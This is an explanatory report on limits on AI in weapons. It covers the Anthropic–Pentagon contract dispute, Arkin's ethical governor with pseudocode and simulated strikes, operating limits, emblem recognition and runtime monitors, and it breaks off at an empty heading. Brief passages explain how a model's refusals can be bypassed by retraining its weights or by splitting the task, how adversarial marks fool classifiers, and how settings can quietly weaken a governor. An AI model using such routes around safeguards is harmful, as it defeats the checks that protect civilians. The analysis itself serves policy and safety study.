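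On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling stands for now. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

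### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. The passage it published allows use for "all lawful purposes" and provides that the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement, but the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual human control of the weapon. Unless another rule requires human control over a particular weapon, OpenAI's clause does not prevent its model from directing it. Anthropic's term would have applied whatever the Pentagon's policy was.

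OpenAI's wording offers some protection against later changes. It cites the directive by its date, January 2023, and the company said its contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when they signed, even if the government relaxes them. A court might have to decide whether the company's reading is right. The agreement still drew strong public criticism, and Legis1 reports a wave of people uninstalling ChatGPT.

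### How a supplier can enforce a limit

A contract is the simplest tool. If the customer breaks a term, the supplier can complain, sue or stop the service. But the supplier first has to find out about the breach, and an army using a model on a classified network won't normally explain each mission to the company that made the model. OpenAI said that some of its staff with security clearances would stay involved, which could help, although they could hardly publish what they saw.

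A supplier has more control over a model that runs on its own servers, because it can log requests, block some of them automatically and cut off a customer. It may be able to do none of this if the customer holds a copy of the model on its own machines. OpenAI said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and not on devices such as drones. A jammed drone cannot reach a distant server, so this limit would keep the models out of the weapons that most need autonomy. But it would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending the coordinates to drones that still have a link.

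A company can also train its model to refuse certain requests. Refusals work even when the company cannot see what the customer is doing, but they depend on the information the model is given. The model might refuse to choose which vehicle to destroy but still rank vehicles by how closely they match a description, and simpler software could then fire at the first on the list. A customer that holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also retrain it to stop refusing.

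Trump's June memorandum makes such limits harder to maintain in the United States. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

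### Switching suppliers

Even a perfectly enforced limit covers only one company's products. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on a number of classified Pentagon systems. This gave Anthropic some leverage, which can be roughly gauged by the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. A supplier that is hard to replace can impose delay and expense, but a buyer willing to bear them can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it turned to OpenAI.

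Many autonomous weapons can be built without a leading AI company. YOLOv5, the image-recognition network reportedly found in Russia's V2U drones, is free to download, and its developers have no practical way to stop an army from using it. Anthropic's refusal could at most keep its own large models out of American weapons. It could not restrain Russia or an American drone maker that trains its own small network.

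If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same term, the government would find it harder to switch. But any of them could win a contract by dropping the term, and the government could still use models with downloadable weights or build its own. Legislation, by contrast, would bind the government whichever supplier it chose. Senator Elissa Slotkin said in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) that the dispute arose because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Her AI Guardrails Act would prohibit lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. MeriTalk describes a bill from Adam Schiff that would require a designated commander to keep final authority over any use of force by AI weapons. Congress would have to pass another law to remove such a limit, whereas the Pentagon can change its directive by itself.

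## How does an ethical governor work?

An ethical governor is a software component that checks each lethal action a robot proposes against coded legal rules and blocks those that fail. It would restrain the weapon itself, whereas policies and contracts restrain the people who order, build and use it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed one for the US Army Research Office in a project that began in 2006, and his team demonstrated a prototype in simulation in 2009. Researchers generally credit Arkin with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to the survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018).

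Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. In his version, the robot's other software finds targets and proposes attacks, and the governor intervenes only before the weapon fires. The project was small, with staff equal to about two full-time people, according to *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army (Arkin, 2009).

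### Arkin's case for ethical robots

In an essay for The World (2013), Arkin assumes that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems to fight it. If so, engineers should try to make those systems obey the law better than soldiers do.

As evidence about soldiers, he cites a 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels.

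A robot feels no anger and does not need to shoot first to save its own life, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Arkin also expects robots to combine information from more sensors than a person can, and to do it faster. He hopes they would avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of reading new information as confirmation of what one already expects. He connects this habit with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

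The survey is good evidence that soldiers under stress break the law, but not that a robot would do better. Troops on the ground committed much of the misconduct it records, such as kicking a civilian or wrecking a house. Arkin's demonstrations used a drone, and the crew of a remotely operated drone isn't in mortal danger either, so an army can remove much of the fear while keeping a person involved in the decision. Robots also lack pity, which sometimes stops a soldier from carrying out an unlawful order.

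*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) summarizes Arkin's position as saying that armies may use killer robots as long as fewer people die than in a war fought by humans. The article also concludes that robots may kill, but on other grounds, because the total number of lives saved is not decisive in just war theory.

### The four parts of the design

The governor is one of four parts. Another, the responsibility advisor, starts running before launch. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that shows the operator the rules for the mission and prompts them to accept responsibility explicitly. The governor blocks all lethal force until someone has accepted responsibility.

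An operator can overrule the governor, and the advisor also handles these overrides. According to Hyman, a science writer who interviewed Arkin, military lawyers would receive a message and review the case afterwards, "which hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". The governor is therefore an absolute barrier only when operators cannot reach the robot or do not want to overrule the governor.

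The Army project also included an online survey, in which 59 per cent of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Fifty-six per cent found it unacceptable for such a robot to take human life. The typical respondent was a young, educated man from America or Western Europe with a positive attitude to robots, and only 11 per cent were women, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion.

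"Ethical behavioural control" builds legal limits into the routines that propose attacks, so that the robot would seldom propose an unlawful one. The governor would act as a second check. In the published demonstrations, however, the team programmed the drone to attack every enemy it identified, which gave the governor attacks to stop.

The remaining part, the ethical adaptor, responds to harm that has already happened. After a strike, it compares the observed damage with the damage the robot had predicted. If the result is worse than expected, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin calls "guilt". As guilt passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons, and at the maximum it loses all of them. This could keep a faulty robot from repeating an error, but it can't prevent the first one, and it works only if the robot can detect whom it has hit.

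### From sensor data to permission to fire

The robot's control system proposes a response, which Arkin writes as ρ, such as releasing a missile at a convoy. The governor, written here as G, lets the response through if it belongs to the set of ethical lethal responses. Otherwise it substitutes the null response, ∅, and the robot does not fire:

```
G(ρ) = ρ    if ρ is in P_l-ethical
G(ρ) = ∅    if ρ is in P_l-unethical
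```

"Ethical" here means only that the response satisfies the coded rules. To determine which set a response belongs to, the governor first turns sensor data into logical statements. The robot's perception software assigns each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ reaches τ, the governor records the statement "TargetDiscriminated" as true. If λ is below τ, the robot is not allowed to fire, but it can move to get a better view. Maps and mission orders supply further statements, for instance that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a hospital.

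Next, the governor retrieves the rules that apply. Each rule is a record that contains its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal origin, a description for human readers, a flag that switches it on or off, and a logical form. The logical form of the rule on cultural property is:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

Prohibitions from the law of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key authorisation. The rules of engagement, an army's own orders on when its forces may fire, can differ between missions. They go into short-term memory and can contain obligations as well as prohibitions.

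The governor then compares the statements with the rules. It permits an attack only if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation is true:

```
permitted(ρ)  ⇔  every c in C_forbidden is false
                 and some c in C_obligate is true
```

The second condition is stricter than the law, which allows soldiers to attack a lawful target but seldom requires it. In Arkin's design, a robot holds fire if no order covers the target. If a programmer omits an obligation from the robot's lists, the robot therefore stays passive even when its commander wanted an attack, whereas omitting a prohibition may lead it to fire on something the law protects.

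An attack that passes both tests still has to go through a routine for proportionality. Each target has a level of "military necessity" from 1 to 5, which limits the harm the robot may cause. The prototype accepts no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. These settings are hypothetical. The routine takes the most effective weapon first and searches for a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm. If even the best point is unacceptable, it tries a weaker weapon. In simplified form, the whole procedure is:

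```
while force is authorised, necessity exists
      and a person has assumed responsibility:

    if λ < τ:                      hold fire, seek better evidence
    else if a prohibition is true: hold fire, report, replan
    else if no obligation is true: hold fire, continue mission
    else:
        for each weapon, most effective first:
            list release points that would destroy the target
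                and violate no prohibition
            choose the point with the least expected harm
            if that harm is acceptable at this necessity level:
                fire and report
        if no weapon qualifies:    hold fire, replan
```

### The funeral and the convoy

In the first of two published demonstrations, a simulated drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where its orders allow attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the group has 20 members, the software rates each as 97 per cent likely to be a combatant, and the threshold is 95 per cent.

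| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the identification certain enough? | λ = 0.97, τ = 0.95 | Yes, so continue |
| Is the target outside the permitted zone? | It is inside | No violation |
| Is it near a hospital? | The only hospital is in another zone | No violation |
| Is it near a cultural landmark? | It is in a cemetery | Violation, so block the attack |

A single violated prohibition is enough for the governor to block the attack. It reports the reason, and the drone resumes its route. The proportionality routine never runs, so the result would be the same even for a target of the highest priority. But once the mourners had walked far enough from the cemetery, the fourth check would no longer stop the attack.

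American forces faced the same choice in Afghanistan in July 2006, when a drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral. They held fire because their rules of engagement did not allow attacks on cemeteries. In this case, the governor matched the soldiers' decision but did not improve on it.

The second demonstration exercises the proportionality routine. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment block to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Its orders require it to attack convoys, and the necessity level is 2, so it may cause only low collateral damage. Arkin's team gave the weapons these hypothetical characteristics:

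| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 feet | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 feet | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 feet | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

To see how the search works, suppose that the hospital is 1,400 feet from the convoy, the apartment block 1,950 feet and the taxi 300 feet. These distances are invented. The routine starts with the GBU-12 and can consider any point within 1,000 feet of the convoy. Three of them give different results:

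| Where the bomb lands | Distance to hospital | Distance to apartment block | Distance to taxi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 feet west of the convoy | 450 feet | 2,169 feet | 996 feet | Prohibited, because it would damage the hospital |
| On the convoy | 1,400 feet | 1,950 feet | 300 feet | Too much harm, because people at both buildings are in range |
| 700 feet east of the convoy | 2,100 feet | 2,072 feet | 762 feet | Permitted, because only the taxi is in range |

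The simulation ended in much the same way. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and accepted that the people in the taxi might die. (The bomb's radii are far too large to be realistic, and no crew would normally aim a guided bomb 700 feet away from its target.)

The routine searches the weapons in order and stops at the first with an acceptable release point, so it never checks whether a weaker one would spare the taxi. By the team's figures, a Hellfire fired at the convoy endangers civilians only within 20 feet. Each missile has a 20 per cent chance of success, but all four together would have a 59 per cent chance if their results were independent. Given the duty to take precautions, a military lawyer might well ask why the drone didn't fire the missiles first. A programmer could make the routine compare all the weapons before choosing one. But someone would first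 have to decide how much chance of success to give up to protect the people in the taxi, because neither the law nor the software specifies this.

### What the simulations tested

The demonstrations showed that the logic works when its inputs are correct. When the prototype had accurate information about a cemetery or a hospital, it blocked the attack or found a way to carry it out within the rules. This was an achievement because it gave critics a program they could examine instead of a proposal they could dismiss as a slogan.

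In the simulation, however, Arkin's team supplied the identity of the enemy soldiers, the location of the cemetery and the reach of each weapon. The team described accurate target discrimination as "a major assumption of this research", and had not yet decided how to combine the robot's own observations with outside intelligence. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies this as the main problem with the governor. Where fighters wear no uniforms, a robot must make fine distinctions correctly before its rules can help.

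For example, the algorithm requires the robot to treat an identified target who surrenders or is wounded as a non-combatant, and to call friendly forces to take the person prisoner. That instruction takes one line of code to write, but recognising a surrender is much harder, and neither demonstration includes one.

Once λ passes the threshold, the governor also discards its remaining uncertainty and treats the target as a combatant. Its proportionality routine then adds up harm to bystanders without allowing for the chance that the target is a civilian. In a group of 20 people, each identified as a combatant with 95 per cent certainty, one would on average be a civilian.

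Most importantly, the simulations of two scripted missions did not test whether a robot would obey the law better than soldiers, which was the claim that motivated the project. To test that, researchers would have to put both through the same situations and count their errors. The Army also did not tell Arkin what it thought of the results. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Hyman.

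### Does the governor deserve its name?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's steam engine governor is dangerously misleading, because it overlooks a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since a runaway engine can wreck the factory. An army wants its robots to obey the law but also wants to win, and a working governor will sometimes make winning harder.

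Arkin's design gives an army several ways to act on that conflict. An officer could lower the threshold for identification, enlarge the permitted zone or raise a target's necessity level from 2 to 5 without changing the laws stored in the robot's long-term memory. An inspector who read the code would still find every prohibition in place. Governors may still work, because armies have their own reasons to keep weapons lawful, including discipline and the fear of prosecution. But anyone who relied on a governor would have to check its settings for each mission as well as its program.

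Matthias also warned that such experiments regulate the battlefield ad hoc, beyond public scrutiny and democratic control. Written rules ought to be easier to inspect than a soldier's conscience, but only if the army publishes them. It has a good reason not to, because an enemy who knew that a drone would never fire near a cemetery would hold meetings in cemeteries. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs uses a simple task to argue more generally that choosing correctly in well-defined moral problems is not enough, because people can trick the machine about which problem it faces.

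Another objection is that a machine cannot be ethical at all. In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias flatly rejects the idea of combat drones that act morally. The governor isn't a moral agent in any demanding sense, since it has no values of its own and would enforce an unjust rule as readily as a just one. But Arkin's design doesn't require it to be one. He wrote in 2007 that "the robot is off the hook regarding responsibility", and he designed the responsibility advisor to assign that responsibility to a person. The governor could still save civilian lives or lead to civilian deaths whatever it is called, though "legal governor" might have been a better name.

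### Can rules replace legal judgement?

Two campaigners against autonomous weapons, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey and the American philosopher Peter Asaro, have raised a more practical difficulty. Sharkey argues that there is no measure of proportionality for a computer to apply, and that weighing civilian lives against military advantage requires an experienced commander. Asaro argues that, unlike the rules of chess, the law of war requires people to interpret it in situations its drafters never imagined.

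The prototype's description of its rule on cultural property prohibits attacks on such property, but the rule's logical form prohibits attacks on targets near it. That makes the rule stricter than the law in one respect, since enemy soldiers standing beside a museum aren't immune from attack. The program also makes no exception for cultural buildings in military use. Both changes make the robot more cautious, but a programmer simplifying another rule could make the robot less cautious without noticing.

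Arkin replies that the law of war is a comparatively easy branch of ethics for a machine. He told Robohub that the reasoning "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". A robot can also hold fire when its rules don't cover a case, which a frightened soldier may not do. Critics should compare such a robot with real soldiers, who misjudge proportionality too.

The governor works well for flat prohibitions, such as the one on attacks outside a given zone, which a computer can check more consistently than a tired pilot. It is much weaker for proportionality. To determine whether the expected harm would be excessive, it looks up the answer in a table of five necessity levels and four degrees of damage. A person made those judgements when filling in the table, before knowing about the hospital, the apartment block or the taxi. If the convoy's importance changes during the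 flight, the number in the robot's memory stays the same until someone updates it.

In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Asaro said that philosophers have to consider whether others could use their work to justify "some terrible new weapon". A government could, for example, cite a governor still in development as a reason to reject a ban today. Arkin's answer follows from his assumption that armies will build these weapons anyway. He has also supported a moratorium on deploying them until robots can meet his standard, so his research does not commit him to fielding them now.

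### Successors

Most later work has moved away from weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner noted in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012) that robots that look after children or old people need moral limits too. In 2017, Arkin and Jaeeun Shim rebuilt the governor for health care. Their version monitors conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. It has the same basic architecture but uses a different kind of rule-based system.

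The British roboticist Alan Winfield developed a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each action a robot could take and filters out the harmful ones. Arkin's governor also predicts harm, but only for attacks, whereas Winfield's robot compares all its options and can detect when doing nothing would be worse. In his best-known experiment, a small robot had to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from rolling into a hole. It could save one, but when two were in danger it often delayed so long that it saved neither.

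*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification to a system of this type. Verification software explores every path the program can take and checks that the program always makes the choice its rules require. This is much stronger evidence than two simulated missions because it covers cases nobody thought to try. But verification covers only the decision logic, so a verified governor that starts from false information will follow its rules correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

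Several designs from 2026 combine such rules with machine learning or apply them continuously:

- *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) is about robot arms. Its governor combines a running estimate of risk with a check of explicit rules.
- *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. Its software steers a robot away from situations in which it would break them, where Arkin's would wait for a bad proposal and veto it.
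- *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises governors for judging single actions or short plans. It proposes a running total of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour, called "mechanical guilt", which auditors could read in real time. The idea resembles Arkin's adaptor, although the adaptor counts only harm from strikes.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" for AI systems in general. It discusses defence separately because an unlawful act by a military system can kill. No armed force appears to have announced a weapon with an ethical governor like Arkin's.

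## What other safeguards can be built into a weapon?

An ethical governor is designed to assess whether an attack would be lawful. Simpler safeguards keep a weapon inside a set area, switch it off after a set time, or make it hold fire when its camera detects a red cross. They need much less legal reasoning, and most are easier to test, but each one prevents only certain kinds of error.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI wrote with the ICRC, divides controls into those on the weapon's settings, those on the place where an army uses it, and human supervision. Some effective controls are outside the weapon. The ICRC observes that many autonomous weapons stay in one place, and that armies sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians away from them. Unlike a gun bolted to the ground, a drone can move into a town, so it needs some other limit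 on where it attacks.

### Operating limits

Before launch, an operator can set bounds on a weapon's area, duration, target types and number of engagements. The weapon may fire only while it is within all four:

```
fire allowed  ⇔  position is inside the area
                 and time since launch ≤ time limit
                 and target belongs to a permitted type
                 and engagements so far < maximum
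```

These limits make the commander's legal task manageable. The ICRC argues in its position paper that a commander activating the weapon must assess whether every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Doubling the sides of a square area quadruples its size, so if the flight time also doubles, the commander has eight times as many square-kilometre-hours to assess.

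The time limit is the most dependable because it needs only a clock. The limit on engagements needs only a counter. It matters for guns and for drones with several missiles, but not for a loitering munition, which circles until it finds something to hit and destroys itself in its first attack. An army can get around this limit by launching more weapons. A limit on target types is harder to enforce because it depends on how well the sensors and software tell one type from another.

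To stay inside its area, a weapon has to determine its position. Satellite navigation makes this easy unless an enemy jams the signal or broadcasts a false one. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, that Russian drones now compare the ground below with stored pictures. The same technique could keep a weapon inside its area when the signal is jammed, though fog or fresh snow could make the pictures hard to match.

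A weapon should also detect when it can no longer determine its location. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes software on NASA drones that warns of dangerous mode changes before they occur, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A munition could run a similar check before searching for targets.

### A munition that hunts one kind of radar

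Suppose an army launches a munition like the Harpy into an area of 20 by 20 kilometres, gives it 30 minutes, and permits it to attack one class of air-defence radar. This mission is cautious because the ICRC lists military radars among the objects that are military by nature, and because the time limit is well below the nine hours that the Harpy can search.

| Possible error | Do the limits prevent it? |
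|---|---|
| The munition attacks a radar in a town 15 km outside the area | Yes, if it has its position right |
| It attacks an airport's radar inside the area | Yes, if the signal differs from the permitted class |
| It attacks two hours after launch, when a ceasefire has begun | Yes |
| It attacks 20 minutes after launch, when a ceasefire has begun | No |
| It attacks a radar that the enemy has parked beside an apartment block | No |
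| It attacks a radar whose crew have surrendered but left it running | No |
| It attacks a friendly unit's radar of the same class | No |
| It attacks a decoy on a school roof that imitates the radar's signal | No |

The limits stop the munition from straying, but they don't protect people near a radar it has correctly identified. Friendly units are also at risk, since Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed air defences.

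The short flight does help indirectly. If a reconnaissance drone films an empty hillside just before launch, the film is at most half an hour old when the munition strikes. If the flight lasted nine hours, refugees might have camped there by then. The limits therefore work best when the commander has already checked the area, although civilians could still arrive within 30 minutes, for example by bus.

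Jamming also makes the area limit more restrictive. Suppose the munition loses its satellite signal and its estimate of its position drifts by up to 100 metres a minute. After 30 minutes, the estimate could be off by 3 kilometres. To be sure of staying inside the square at the end of the flight, the munition would have to keep 3 kilometres away from every edge. That leaves 14 by 14 kilometres, about half the original area.

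### Recognising protected objects

A camera could catch some of the errors that operating limits miss, such as an attack on a radar next to a clinic. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes a "minimally just" weapon that looks for a short list of protected things, including the red cross emblem, signs of surrender, and the stored locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites. People choose the target as usual. If the weapon then detects something on the list that the planners did not expect, it overrides the order and switches to a fail-safe action.

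Such a veto could also go into ordinary guided weapons, for example to stop a missile that someone has mistakenly aimed at a Red Cross building. The veto is much simpler than Arkin's governor because it does not weigh proportionality or interpret rules of engagement. Galliott and Scholz argue that more complex machine logic creates more opportunities for fatal errors.

Because this safeguard is so simple, it protects only what is on the weapon's list. Most civilians and their homes carry no emblem. An officer could also weaken the safeguard by telling the weapon to expect every emblem in the area. After aborting, the weapon needs somewhere safe to go, which it may be unable to reach if it aborts in the last second of a dive.

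An enemy might paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. The law forbids this, and Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious sightings with the Red Cross. Someone could also alter a genuine emblem so that software fails to recognise it. In one experiment they discuss, researchers added marks resembling wear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another team found that a system recognised the sign every time when it first had to locate it in the whole picture, a step the original test had skipped by cropping the pictures by hand. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the system would work against an enemy who kept changing the marks.

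Painted emblems are also meant for human eyes, and a thermal camera may not pick up red paint at night. In *A next-generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and Krantz (2024) propose an emblem that sensors could detect on several frequencies, with encryption and authentication to prevent misuse. This could protect a hospital from a weapon that has no ordinary camera. But broadcasting a hospital's location would also make it easier for an army that attacks hospitals on purpose to find it.

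### Confidence thresholds

Arkin's governor blocks an attack when the software's certainty about a target is below a set threshold, and a weapon without a governor can do the same. A higher threshold prevents more attacks on doubtful targets but lets more genuine targets escape. The number of mistakes also depends on what is in the area.

Suppose that software has to pick out rocket launchers among civilian trucks. Raising its threshold for accepting an object as a target might cut the share of trucks it accepts from 2 to 0.5 per cent, but also cut the share of launchers it accepts from 90 to 70 per cent. These figures are invented, but a higher threshold generally reduces both shares.

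| Objects in the area | Threshold | Launchers accepted | Trucks accepted | Trucks as a share of accepted targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers, 1,000 trucks | Low | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| 100 launchers, 1,000 trucks | High | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| 10 launchers, 1,000 trucks | Low | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 10 launchers, 1,000 trucks | High | 7 | 5 | 42% |

The share of mistakes is about six times as large where launchers are rare, even with the same software and high threshold. Using a threshold on a road full of commuters could therefore be reckless even if it worked well against an armoured column.

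A neural network may also give a high confidence score to something unlike anything in its training data, and a confidence threshold does not block mistakes that score above it.

A weapon needs a rule for missing information. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) presents a monitor for swarms of surveillance drones that reports "unknown" when poor communications deprive it of evidence, instead of silently giving an all-clear. A weapon needs to make the same distinction, because if smoke blocks its camera, a red cross could be present but undetected.

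### Abort links and jamming

A person watching the radar could see a bus arrive and call off the attack. ICRC (2019) called human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". To intervene, the operator needs enough time, a working link to the weapon and an understanding of the situation, according to ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*.

Jamming can cut the link between a weapon and its human operator, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the weapon does if that happens. If it holds fire, anyone with a good enough jammer can defeat it. If it carries on, it operates without a human check wherever the enemy is jamming. An army under fire has strong reasons to let it carry on.

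This pressure is visible in Ukraine, where jamming is the main reason software already steers many drones over the last stretch. A newer Russian drone may go further. Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, describes a Molniya that hit a Ukrainian facility and turned out to have no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. Its source is again Beskrestnov, who expects navigation, target acquisition and attack to become fully autonomous. Without a link, nobody could have aborted that attack. But the wreck does not show whether a person or the software chose the target, because the Russians could have programmed in the facility's location before launch.

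Jamming therefore prevents a human from aborting an attack and gives armies a reason to build weapons that don't need a human. Jamming protects defenders less once drones no longer depend on radio, so defenders have to try to fool the drones' recognition software instead. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as one way to do this. Such deception makes recognition errors more likely just as people lose the ability to correct them.

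Engineers can reduce the trade-off by adding a short coded stop message, which needs much less radio capacity than live video and so may get through jamming that blocks the picture. This would help with the ceasefire that begins after launch, because headquarters could broadcast the code to every munition in the air. It would help less with the bus, since an operator who has lost the video may not find out that the bus is there. The code would need authentication, or the enemy could send it.

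### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

A munition that reaches its time limit without finding a target still has a live warhead. It can self-destruct, dive onto a point the operator chose beforehand, or disarm its fuse and come down. All three options prevent a late attack and work without a radio link. Successful self-destruction also prevents the munition from injuring someone who finds it months later.

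A weapon that self-destructs over a village can still hurt people, so it must locate itself accurately. A disarmed munition still contains explosives that someone must clear. Self-destruct and disarming mechanisms also sometimes fail, which is why rules on mines set standards for them. If one in a hundred failed, 10,000 munitions that found no target would leave about 100 live warheads on the ground.

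### No learning after launch

Engineers can store a neural network's parameters in memory that the weapon cannot rewrite in flight, and use a digital signature to check before launch that nobody has altered them. The weapon then flies with the same software that testers approved. This addresses the ICRC's concern about weapons that keep learning after launch.

However, freezing software does not make it correct. A network trained on summer pictures will make the same mistakes in snow every time. The ban is also hard to word. Many tracking programs update their image of the target from frame to frame, because a truck looks different as a drone gets closer. Some people would count that as learning, but the drone could not follow the truck without it.

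The December 2025 draft of the expert group's text avoided this problem by ruling out only "significant" changes to mission parameters without human intervention. But someone would still have to decide which changes are significant. An army may need updates between flights to keep up with new camouflage, and the proper safeguard for those is to test each new version.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

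Nobody can test a large neural network on every image it might receive. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) consider rare faults in learned components inevitable and such components unsuitable for handling safety-critical tasks alone. The usual remedy is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor checks how close the machine is to a safety limit. When it gets too close, the monitor hands control to a backup that engineers have verified.

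*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. A munition's backup, for example, could disarm the warhead and fly to an empty field without needing to recognise radars.

A crewed fighter has provided some of the best evidence that such a monitor can enforce an area limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. The software keeps predicting what would happen if the jet began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. From the prediction it calculates a safety margin, *h*, and then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

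```
command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command
λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))
```

Far from any limit, *h* is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, *h* is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the monitor intervenes. If β is 1, for example, the backup's share of control is 5 per cent when *h* is 3 and 61 per cent when *h* is 0.5.

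The pilot then tried to cross a virtual fence, climb above 22,700 feet, descend below 18,700 feet and pull more than 4 g. In 14 tests over five flights, the monitor kept the jet within the fence and the altitude limits. The jet briefly exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because its controls behaved in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. The model also treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind, so the mathematical guarantee holds only to the extent that the real jet behaves like the model.

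The test suggests that a monitor could keep a drone inside its area even if the main software directed it to leave, provided that the drone's position data is correct. It provides much less evidence about choosing targets, because a computer can calculate the distance to a boundary, but no sensor provides a comparable measure of whether a man in a field is a civilian.

Most monitors protect the vehicle itself, for instance from collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also checks whether a command would take a car into a restricted region or use up its remaining budget. These limits are closer to the ones a weapon would operate under. Bansal, Sha and colleagues point out that simple monitors perform so poorly that they limit the whole system. They let the monitor use the output of learned components, which designers normally prohibit, and derive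 conditions under which the safety guarantees still hold. A monitor that relied on a neural network to identify civilians would also have to meet such conditions, and nobody appears to have shown that one can.

Monitors can also contain faults. For the NASA drones, engineers proved that the monitors' code was correct, and used randomised tests and measurements to check that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. Any remaining fault is more serious when a weapon is mass-produced. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, but an army that buys thousands of cheap drones would probably prefer to pay for only one design.

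### Event logs

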